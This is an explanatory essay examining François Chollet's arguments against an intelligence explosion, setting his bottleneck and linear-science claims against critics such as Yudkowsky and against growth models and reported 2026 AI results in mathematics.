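# François Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

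## What Chollet claimed in 2017 and 2019

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, runaway rise in machine intelligence, caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. People have argued about the idea since the 1960s. Some AI researchers treat it as a serious danger, while others think it rests on a mistake about how intelligence and technology develop. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, is one of the best-known doubters. He made his case in a 2017 essay and restated it in weaker terms in a 2019 podcast interview.

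### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had already described the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people do. Since people had managed to design this machine, it should be able to design one better than itself. That successor would be a better designer in turn, and the step would repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the process as a chain in which AI₁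 creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but not to expect improvements of any particular size or speed. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. Ord shows that capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

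A common way to model the loop is the equation $dA/dt = kA^{p}$, where $A$ is the system's capability, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $p$ sets how strongly current capability affects the rate of improvement. When $p = 0$, there is no feedback and growth is linear. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Growth is exponential at $p = 1$ and hyperbolic above 1, where $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola is meant to fit only part of the rise, since nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely capable.

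Growth can be exponential and still be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have faster growth in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

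The mechanism behind all of this is recursive self-improvement, in which a system's output makes the system better at producing further output. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. A stricter usage comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), self-improvement is recursive in his sense only if it increases the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. The same paper describes the singularity as the hypothesized end state, the explosion as the process leading there, and recursive self-improvement as the driver of that process. Chollet uses "recursive self-improvement" about as broadly as Ord does, so he can apply it to science, empires and savings accounts.

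### The 2017 essay

In 2019 Chollet was a software engineer and AI researcher at Google. He had released Keras in 2015, a free and widely used software library for building neural networks.

Chollet's essay was out by 1 December 2017, when the computer scientist Daniel Lemire linked to it on his blog in *Science and Technology links (December 1st, 2017)*. Lemire (2017) found it convincing and noted that he had made much the same points a week earlier. Readers that month knew the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but it also circulates under a milder title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which the Lifeboat Foundation uses for its copy of the opening. To defend the milder title, Chollet needs only to show that the reasons for expecting an explosion are weak, even if he cannot rule one out.

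Critics objected to the word "impossibility" in the essay's title. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *Quickies* that nothing in the essay came close to the "impossibility advertised in the title". His colleague Boaz Barak, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. The longest response was Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It reproduces the essay passage by passage and disputes most of it.

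Chollet first objects that believers picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could be made more intelligent at will, regardless of its surroundings. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that humans are good at the problem of being human just as octopuses are good at the problem of being octopuses. He adds that people with extraordinary IQs do not gain extraordinary power over the world, which he takes as a sign that their environment limits them more than their brains do.

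Chollet then says that self-improvement is everywhere. Better manufacturing robots help to build better manufacturing robots. A larger empire has more soldiers to expand with, and a richer investor has more money to invest. He argues that none of these has exploded, because other parts of each system become bottlenecks and opposing forces build up. His main example is science, whose progress he calls "measurably linear". He had already made this claim in a 2012 essay, "The Singularity is not coming".

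Much of Chollet's wording is absolute. He writes that bottlenecks arise "inevitably" and that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". He also asks whether future superhuman AIs will be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and in the text that MIRI reproduces he answers, "No, no more than any of us can." He is denying the central step in Good's chain, in which a machine designs its own superior. He did expect civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI, through the work of countless people over a very long time.

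### The interview

The interview appeared on 14 September 2019 as episode 38 of what its host, Lex Fridman, then called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast: the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* (2019). Fridman opened by asking which of Chollet's ideas had drawn the most heat online, and Chollet chose the essay. They stayed on the subject for most of the first 27 minutes. The case he made there has three parts:

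- Intelligence is not a property of a brain alone. It emerges from a brain, a body and an environment acting together, so it makes little sense to imagine one of them growing smarter and smarter by itself.
- Improving one part of a system exposes a bottleneck elsewhere. When many parts depend on one another, a gain in one of them soon runs up against the limits of the rest.
- Science already improves itself, and it has not exploded. Scientific results lead to computers and the internet, which speed up science, yet Chollet says that progress stays linear while the people and money going into it grow exponentially.

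Chollet's argument depends mainly on the bottleneck claim. His point about brains and environments is a reason to think that an intelligent system has many interdependent parts, and his example of science is meant to show how such a system behaves in practice.

Chollet uses the word "friction" for the difficulties that grow as a self-improving system advances. He asked Fridman to imagine a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. On Earth, air resistance would hold it to some top speed, and without air, some other limit would apply, such as the speed of light. In science, he said, friction comes from having to coordinate ever more researchers, from the years newcomers must spend learning what is already known, and from experiments that grow more expensive because the cheap ones have already been done.

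### How strong the 2019 claim is

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Chollet why an intelligence explosion was "not possible", and Chollet made a weaker claim. He said that one can "absolutely accelerate" any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that what happens to a self-improving system is "typically not explosion". This is a generalization from other systems, so it allows for exceptions. When Fridman pressed him on whether AI had any way of escaping the friction, Chollet said that science was a very good model for what a self-improving superhuman AI would do. He called this his intuition and said it was "not like a mathematical proof of anything". He was arguing against what he regarded as a dominant narrative.

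Fridman brought up AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten the best human players, and asked whether something like exponential growth of ability could happen within one category of tasks. Chollet also conceded that this was "probably possible to some extent" in "a specific vertical", meaning a single narrow field. He moved straight on to science and never said which fields he would include.

This leaves a gap in Chollet's case, because designing AI systems is arguably a vertical too. Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, but the loop needs only a machine that is better at designing machines. If ability could take off in that one field, a defender of the explosion would have most of what the argument requires. Chollet would then have to show that bottlenecks outside the field, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, stop the gains from spreading.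 His general remarks about bottlenecks suggest he would say this, but in the interview he doesn't argue it for AI research in particular.

Chollet thought human-level intelligence was not very close, but saw "no reason why we won't achieve it at some point". He disliked the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it puts every kind of intelligence on a single scale. When asked about existential threats near the end of the episode, he declined to predict the dangers of AI in fifty or a hundred years. He worried more about recommendation algorithms, algorithmic bias and whoever controls such systems.

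Chollet claims that science as a whole progresses *linearly*, as though $p$ were 0 in the equation above. This is a stronger claim than he needs for his conclusion. If $p$ were one half, progress would not be linear, but it still would not explode. Evidence that science or AI has been speeding up therefore counts against his description of science, but does not by itself establish Good's conclusion. If science has been linear, that is evidence against an explosion in AI only to the extent that AI research meets the same friction.

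### What changed between the two versions

The 2017 essay already contains all three parts of the 2019 case, as well as the admission that recursive self-improvement is real. In the 2019 passage on the intelligence explosion, Chollet drops the no-free-lunch theorem. He still says that all intelligence is specialized, but he now grants that every intelligent system has "some degree of generality", which is easier to defend than the essay's flat statement that general intelligence does not exist. He also does not repeat his denial that a superhuman AI could build an AI greater than itself. Without that denial, his disagreement with Good is less about whether machines can design better machines and more about how much each round gains, where his argument is stronger.

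In the interview, Chollet cites work by the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen, published after the essay, that used expert ratings of past discoveries to test whether science is accelerating. He also suggests that progress stays linear because research works like a market, in that when investment and progress fall off, easier discoveries remain and someone steps in to make them. Nothing like this market argument appears in the passages that Yudkowsky answers, and it is slightly in tension with the argument about bottlenecks. If resources adjust to keep progress at the pace the community expects, then progress is linear partly because of how much people choose to invest, and a sudden influx of cheap AI researchers might not be constrained by that choice.

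### The "belief system" remark

Chollet also told Fridman he thought the essay had met such hostility because, for many people, AI is "more like a belief system" than a subfield of computer science. He said these people believe that the world is heading for a singularity after which humans will be obsolete. This belief is part of who they are, he said, and questioning it is almost like telling them that God doesn't exist. He compared the singularity story to religious myths in which a final catastrophe gives way to a new order, and said that people need such stories to make sense of timescales too long for prediction.

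This may well explain why some of his critics were angry, which is mainly what he offered it for, but it answers none of their objections. A view held for quasi-religious reasons can still be correct, and whether each generation of AI would gain enough, quickly enough, depends on facts about AI. Yudkowsky, whatever his motives, had replied to the essay almost line by line, after remarking that Chollet had "kept to the object-level arguments".

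Fridman said that most people who had actually built anything one could call AI would agree with Chollet, and that the pushback came from imagination rather than science. Chollet replied, "That's correct." The opening of Chollet's essay, as the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces it, suggests otherwise. It cites a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29% of respondents called an intelligence explosion "likely" or "highly likely", and a further 21% considered it a serious possibility.

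## Is intelligence a property of the brain alone?

Chollet's claim about bottlenecks starts from his view that intelligence depends on a brain, a body and an environment together. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people who expect an explosion think of intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, as height is a property of a building. On that view, one could keep improving the brain, much as one adds floors to a building. Chollet thinks the word "intelligence" loses its meaning if the body or the environment is missing.

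Chollet argues that intelligence is not a property of the brain alone, partly because all intelligence is specialized. People are born with priors, which are knowledge or assumptions that a learner has before seeing any data, about such things as objects, time, and agents with goals. Children learn language very easily, but adults have little working memory and find it hard to think even five or ten years ahead. In a thought experiment from the 2017 essay, a newly created human brain has to control the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. Chollet doubts that it would survive more than a few days, because it starts out expecting hands that grab and eyes that move in a head.

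Chollet also argues that much of human intelligence lies outside the head. Someone who writes a note or a computer program records some of their thinking in a form other people can use. He regards science as a superhuman problem-solving system that runs on brains, books, computers and institutions. According to the essay, children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and a smart person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape".

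Chollet uses Einstein to show how circumstances limit very smart people. He argues that Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk. *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (Mind Matters, 2018) reprints a passage from the essay in which Chollet says he knew of no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA and reported one of 124.

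Einstein is an awkward example because he published special relativity in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, without a university post. He did have physics journals to read and a problem that was ready to be solved, so Chollet's remark about the right time still applies.

Chollet also argues that one person cannot design an intelligence greater than their own in a single lifetime, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the same reasoning would show that nobody will ever solve any unsolved problem. Nearly all of those billions also lived before there were computers, so there have been few real attempts. And even if Chollet is right about a lone human, AI developers can run many copies of a system at once. Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone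 seldom makes people influential, citing the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he still thought that simulating average people in larger numbers and at higher speed would lead to faster discoveries.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet's essay offers as proof that general intelligence does not exist, assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. Suppose a searcher has a finite set of places to look, each with a hidden value, and every way of assigning values to places is equally likely. The values already seen then carry no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing where to look next does better on average than picking at random. A method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

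Aaronson considered this a trivial fact about random problems, and thought it a bad sign that Chollet had used it to draw conclusions about AI. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky explained the objection using a coin flip example. Suppose a coin has come up heads four times in a row, and someone has to predict the fifth flip. Of the 32 possible sequences of five flips, two begin with four heads, and one of these ends in heads and the other in tails. If all sequences are equally likely, the probability of heads is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand heads, so anyone who started from this prior could never learn from experience.

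Now suppose that the coin has a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads, and that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. With four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. To check this, weight each value of $\theta$ by $\theta^4$, its probability of producing four heads, and take the average of $\theta$:

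$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^5\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^4\,d\theta} = \frac{1/6}{1/5} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The two answers differ only because the priors differ. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes the first prior, under which past observations don't help predict future ones, but the world has regularities. Laplace's rule can detect a bias in either direction without assuming one beforehand. If the coin is fair, the rule loses little accuracy, since its predictions soon settle near 1/2.

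Yudkowsky uses the example to rank methods by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is right for one kind of coin, while Laplace's rule adapts to a coin with any bias. A person can also recognize a pattern such as HTTHTTHTT and predict the next flip almost with certainty, where Laplace's rule would only approach a one-third chance of heads. None of these methods works in every conceivable world, but some work in far more real situations than others. People have walked on the Moon because they are more general than octopuses in this sense.

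The theorem therefore does not support the essay's claim about general intelligence. Chollet's milder 2019 claim, that all intelligence is specialized to some degree, doesn't depend on the theorem. That idea is still defended in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialize. But specialization does little to rule out an explosion. Natural selection did not fit people for the task of building AI, as Yudkowsky notes, so a machine that specialized in it might be able to do much better than they do.

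### Chimpanzees, geniuses and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet's evidence about IQ comes from comparing people with one another. Yudkowsky objects that people are too similar for the lives of those with very high IQs to reveal much about what a far larger or faster mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. He is also unlikely to have had complex mental machinery that others lack, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If an ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the parts. The objection removes some of Chollet's evidence, but it gives no reason to expect much from a larger or faster mind.

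Yudkowsky argues for the importance of the brain by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon. Chollet can answer that culture makes most of the difference, since a human without it is only another ape. But chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, have never learned algebra, so the brain must matter a great deal as well. The comparison is less helpful on the question of speed. Human brains made the technology possible, but it accumulated very slowly. *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 200,000 years before anyone built a rocket, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering.

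Yudkowsky's example of fast progress is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries and passed it on through teaching and game records. The original AlphaGo learned from a large collection of recorded human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself, and after three days was far better than any person. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an AI could not overtake human reasoning and science in the same way.

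There is at least one fairly strong reason to doubt that AlphaGo Zero's success would carry over to fields such as biology or economics. AlphaGo Zero did not need human knowledge of Go, but it did need a simulation of the game to learn from. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can simulate it completely and play millions of games in a few days. Nobody has a simulator of that quality for a living cell or an economy.

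Yudkowsky has a stronger objection to the step from "some" to "a lot". Everybody agrees that a learner needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but it may not need enough to slow progress significantly. An AI might learn to use an octopus body in three days, and people have learned to fly airplanes, which their ancestors never had to do. The same objection applies to externalized intelligence. An AI can read what people have written in books and online, and its developers can copy a trained system, whereas every child has to start again.

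The part of Chollet's argument that holds up is his claim that ability depends on data, tools and problems, and that a better brain does not automatically come with more of them. How much this limits an AI varies by field and can't be determined from a definition of intelligence.

### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

The essay makes the testable claim that, at present, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". In posts from March 2026, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet added another reason to expect little from better brains. He described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and wrote that increasing it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, and that at some point "any improvement is marginal". The last phrase is from the longer quotation in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* by Towell, who agrees that intelligence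 is not a single quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. If human brains are already close to the bound, replacing them with a better solver and changing nothing else should achieve little.

Something close to this happened in mathematics in 2026. The famous problems had been public for decades, the literature was available, and research in pure mathematics needs hardly any equipment. The main change was the solver. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 that bears on how the prime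 numbers are spaced.

Many of these problems had long gone unsolved. OpenAI chose ten for a first batch of results because their main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that batch in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A much larger batch followed on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, of which 63 percent are full solutions. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI says almost all of the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

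Counterexamples make up just 21 percent of OpenAI's results, which suggests that the machines were doing more than searching quickly for them. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples account for a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She was a gifted specialist with a whole field of colleagues around her, and that had not been enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his surprise at finding a favorite technique of his, along with two papers that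 use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The model relied on externalized intelligence, as Chollet would expect, but every mathematician had access to the same papers, and none had seen that they applied to these problems.

For much of mathematics, then, brains were what limited progress. Chollet could reply that the machines won through speed, memory and breadth of reading, and that their conversion ratio is no better than a person's. That may be true, but an intelligence explosion requires only that machines do the work better, for whatever reason. He could also point out that it took a civilization to build the solver, which learned from human writing and runs on an enormous number of chips. People had also prepared the problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom curated a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős and worked out sensible versions of the vague ones (Quanta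 Magazine, 2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", in some cases because somebody noticed that they had been solved years earlier. Better organization evidently helps, but it cannot explain a jump from at most four major problems a year to 32 in six months.

### Fields that need experiments

Better thinking helps more in mathematics than in most fields, because getting from a problem to a proof takes almost entirely thought, and software such as Lean can check the proof without physical experiments. In biology, cells take days to grow and clinical trials take years, however clever the person who designed them. Suppose that thinking takes up a share $f$ of a project's time and that nothing can shorten the rest. Even infinitely fast thinking would then speed the project up by a factor of only $1/(1-f)$, which is 20 if $f$ is 95 percent but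 1.25 if $f$ is 20 percent. The formula slightly underestimates the speedup, because a better thinker may also need fewer experiments.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it is strong. This agrees with Chollet's view that intelligence is not a single scale.

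A new bottleneck has already appeared in mathematics. In October 2026 Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the new proofs, and that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. Chollet's account predicts that bottlenecks will shift in this way. But human understanding limits further progress only if people must understand each result before people or machines can build on it. One of OpenAI's papers proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the same release already cite it.

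AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones need many chips. Chollet wrote in the essay that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster and who could use computers but not run new experiments in physics or biology. They would have to run smaller AI experiments that finished sooner, so he allowed that progress might be only 50 times faster. That figure is a guess, but even a far smaller gain would contradict Chollet's statement.

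## Science as a self-improving system that has not exploded

Chollet's main evidence that bottlenecks stop self-improvement is the history of science, which he says has progressed at a steady pace for a century or more despite better tools and exponentially growing resources. He expects a self-improving AI to behave the same way.

### Where the linear claim comes from

Chollet made this argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). By the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet in his judgment, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. His explanation is that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries, and everyone after them works harder to make smaller ones. He thinks, for instance, that no information theorist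 will ever match the 1948 paper that founded the field.

Chollet had no data, so he built a toy model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with an impact and a required effort, both random numbers between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline. He concludes that exponentially growing resources only cancel out the decline, which leaves linear progress.

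The numbers fit a square root much better than an exponential decline, which would have the same ratio at every step. The second researcher achieves 39 percent as much as the first, but the third achieves 79 percent as much as the second. Suppose researchers take every discovery whose impact is at least $t$ times the effort it requires. While $t$ is above 1, their total effort is proportional to $1/t^2$ and their total impact to $1/t$, so impact grows as the square root of effort. With Chollet's settings, the first three researchers should then add impacts of about 816, 338 and 259. Under a square-root law, exponentially growing resources produce exponential progress at half the growth rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries. Chollet's model therefore does not support his claim about science, though it does help his case about AI.

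In 2019 he compared the growing difficulty to the air resistance that holds a self-accelerating device to some top speed. Whether there is a top speed depends on how quickly the resistance grows. Suppose the device pushes in proportion to its speed $v$, while drag grows with the square of the speed, as it roughly does for a fast object in air:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = av - bv^2.$$

The speed levels off at $a/b$. If drag grew only in proportion to speed, the right-hand side would be $(a-b)v$, and the device would keep accelerating whenever $a$ was larger than $b$. Chollet's conclusion therefore requires friction that grows faster than the push, not just friction that grows forever.

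### The survey of Nobel discoveries

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet supported the linear claim with work by Michael Nielsen, a survey that Nielsen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison described in *The Atlantic* in 2018. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Ninety-three physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to the passage reprinted on the blog Nanopolitan (2018). Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

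The results were less uniform than the "flat graph across all disciplines" that Chollet described to Fridman. According to New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder*, physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did better than those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. None of the three fields shows anything like exponential growth in the importance of its best discoveries.

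But the survey could hardly have shown such growth. Each field has one Nobel Prize a year, so the survey compares the quality of a nearly fixed number of winners and would miss a large rise in the number of important discoveries. Choosing the more important of two discoveries also doesn't show how much more important it is. The later discovery would win nearly every comparison whether each decade's discoveries were ten times or a hundred times as important as the previous decade's. The prizes also leave out computer science, the field that produced Chollet's main examples of science speeding itself up.

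In the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen explain that the graph stops at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committees had so far honored only three discoveries made since 1990, too few to rate. They found the shortage itself suggestive, but it might equally mean that the committees are working through a backlog.

The survey better supports the weaker claim that each discovery of a given size now takes more work. Far more scientists were publishing in 1980 than in 1950, so the winners, chosen from a larger pool, should have become more impressive, but in the survey they didn't. Collison and Nielsen concluded, in a passage the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, that science had "slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent". Chollet's argument also depends on this claim, but it is not the same as linear progress, and it leaves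 open how an AI that supplied its own researchers would fare.

### The same record in different units

Boaz Barak disagrees with Chollet, arguing that science has been accelerating because its results improve its tools. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. However, Chollet accepts all of these examples, and Barak offers no measurement showing that the gains outweigh the growing difficulty.

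In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says Chollet's denial that self-improving systems can grow exponentially is "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale". An economy is full of bottlenecks, but people look for ways around them and have, on the whole, succeeded. This decisively answers Chollet's universal claim, but it doesn't establish much about an explosion, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes over two decades to double. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blames human bureaucracy.

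A standard equation from the economics of innovation makes the disagreement more exact:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kE^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $E$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate or hinder one another's work. A larger $\beta$ means that proportional improvements become harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ measures the returns to research effort. When $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is the number of times $A$ doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

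Suppose effort grows at a constant rate $g$ because society keeps hiring more researchers. $A$ then settles into exponential growth at the rate $rg$, and the number of times it has doubled rises linearly. *Is Science Slowing Down?* gives the example of Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 percent a year, which one can call exponential growth or a steady one doubling every two years or so. Chollet and his critics may therefore be describing the same history when he calls progress linear and they call it exponential.

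Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), the original posting of the same essay, treats constant progress from exponentially growing inputs as the natural expectation. If ten early psychologists made ten great discoveries in a generation, nobody should expect 100,000 psychologists to make 100,000. This agrees with Chollet's description of science, but it also means that the description fits any positive value of $r$. Whether AI research explodes depends on the value of $r$.

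### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and take $\lambda = 1$. The equation becomes $dA/dt = kA^{2-1/r}$, the general feedback equation of Good's argument with $p = 2 - 1/r$. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the rest go as follows:

| Returns to effort, $r$ | First three doublings, in months | What follows |
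|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | Growth in a straight line |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | Infinite after about 9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | Infinite after about 41 months |

An explosion in this model requires $r$ to be above 1. The linear progress Chollet describes requires $r$ to be 0.5, which is the value implied by the square-root law in his toy model. He concluded from a second model that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless people kept giving it more computing power, but he had assumed that the total value of all the AI's discoveries was finite. He also admitted that progress could be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained.

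$r$ can be high even when progress takes more and more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year. Dividing Moore's law's annual growth rate of 35 percent by 7 percent gives an $r$ of about 5, which is far above the threshold even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

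This figure is a count of transistors, though, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research done with it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. A model on the blog of CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, is even more pessimistic. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, as returns in chess suggest, then intelligence after time $T$ grows like $T \log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

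Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$ in a 2025 model of AI software progress, with 1.2 in the middle. Those values produce anything from progress slower than Chollet's straight line to a very fast explosion. Even the middle value produces no sudden leap if the first doubling takes a year. A large initial boost from AI labor would shorten every duration in the table.

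### Which kinds of friction would AI meet?

Chollet named three sources of friction in science: coordination, training and the cost of experiments. The first two depend heavily on human abilities. *As Science Evolves* counts 941,000 journal articles published in 2006, which cited more than 4 million earlier ones, and the number of publications was growing by 5.5 percent a year. No person can read more than a small fraction of these articles, whereas each copy of a trained AI starts with everything the original learned.

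On coordination, Yudkowsky cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won against thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes the result to show how badly human brains combine when only speech connects them. AI systems can exchange far more information, though large groups of them may still repeat one another's work.

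The third source of friction is harder to escape, because AI experiments need chips. Suppose effort is $E = L^{a}C^{1-a}$, where $L$ is labor and $C$ is computing power. If AI multiplies the labor while the stock of chips stays fixed, effort grows only as $A^{a}$, and progress speeds up only if $a \times r$ is above 1. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers running 1,000 times faster might bring 50-fold progress implies that $1{,}000^{a} = 50$, so $a$ is about 0.57. The threshold for $r$ then rises from 1 to about 1.8. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, there would be no explosion, because each doubling would take about 20 percent longer than the last.

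So under ordinary assumptions, a number that Yudkowsky offered against Chollet is enough to bring Chollet's bottleneck back. That number was an offhand guess, and better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which lowers the threshold again. But the bottleneck could also be tighter. If extra labor is useless without extra chips, $A$ grows only as $t^{r}$, which is linear at $r = 1$.

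The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued similarly in 2014 that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises steeply with its intelligence, a machine twice as capable may need longer for the next doubling. He pointed to chipmakers such as Intel, where large teams already used computers to design better computers without causing an explosion. The engineers were a fixed part of that loop because they didn't get any faster, so the example is weaker evidence about a loop in which machines replace them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will do much of the work of building AI, but expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction and duplicated work cancel a growing share of what additional agents contribute. In terms of the equation, he expects a low $\lambda$.

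### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that, because of bottlenecks, overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments.

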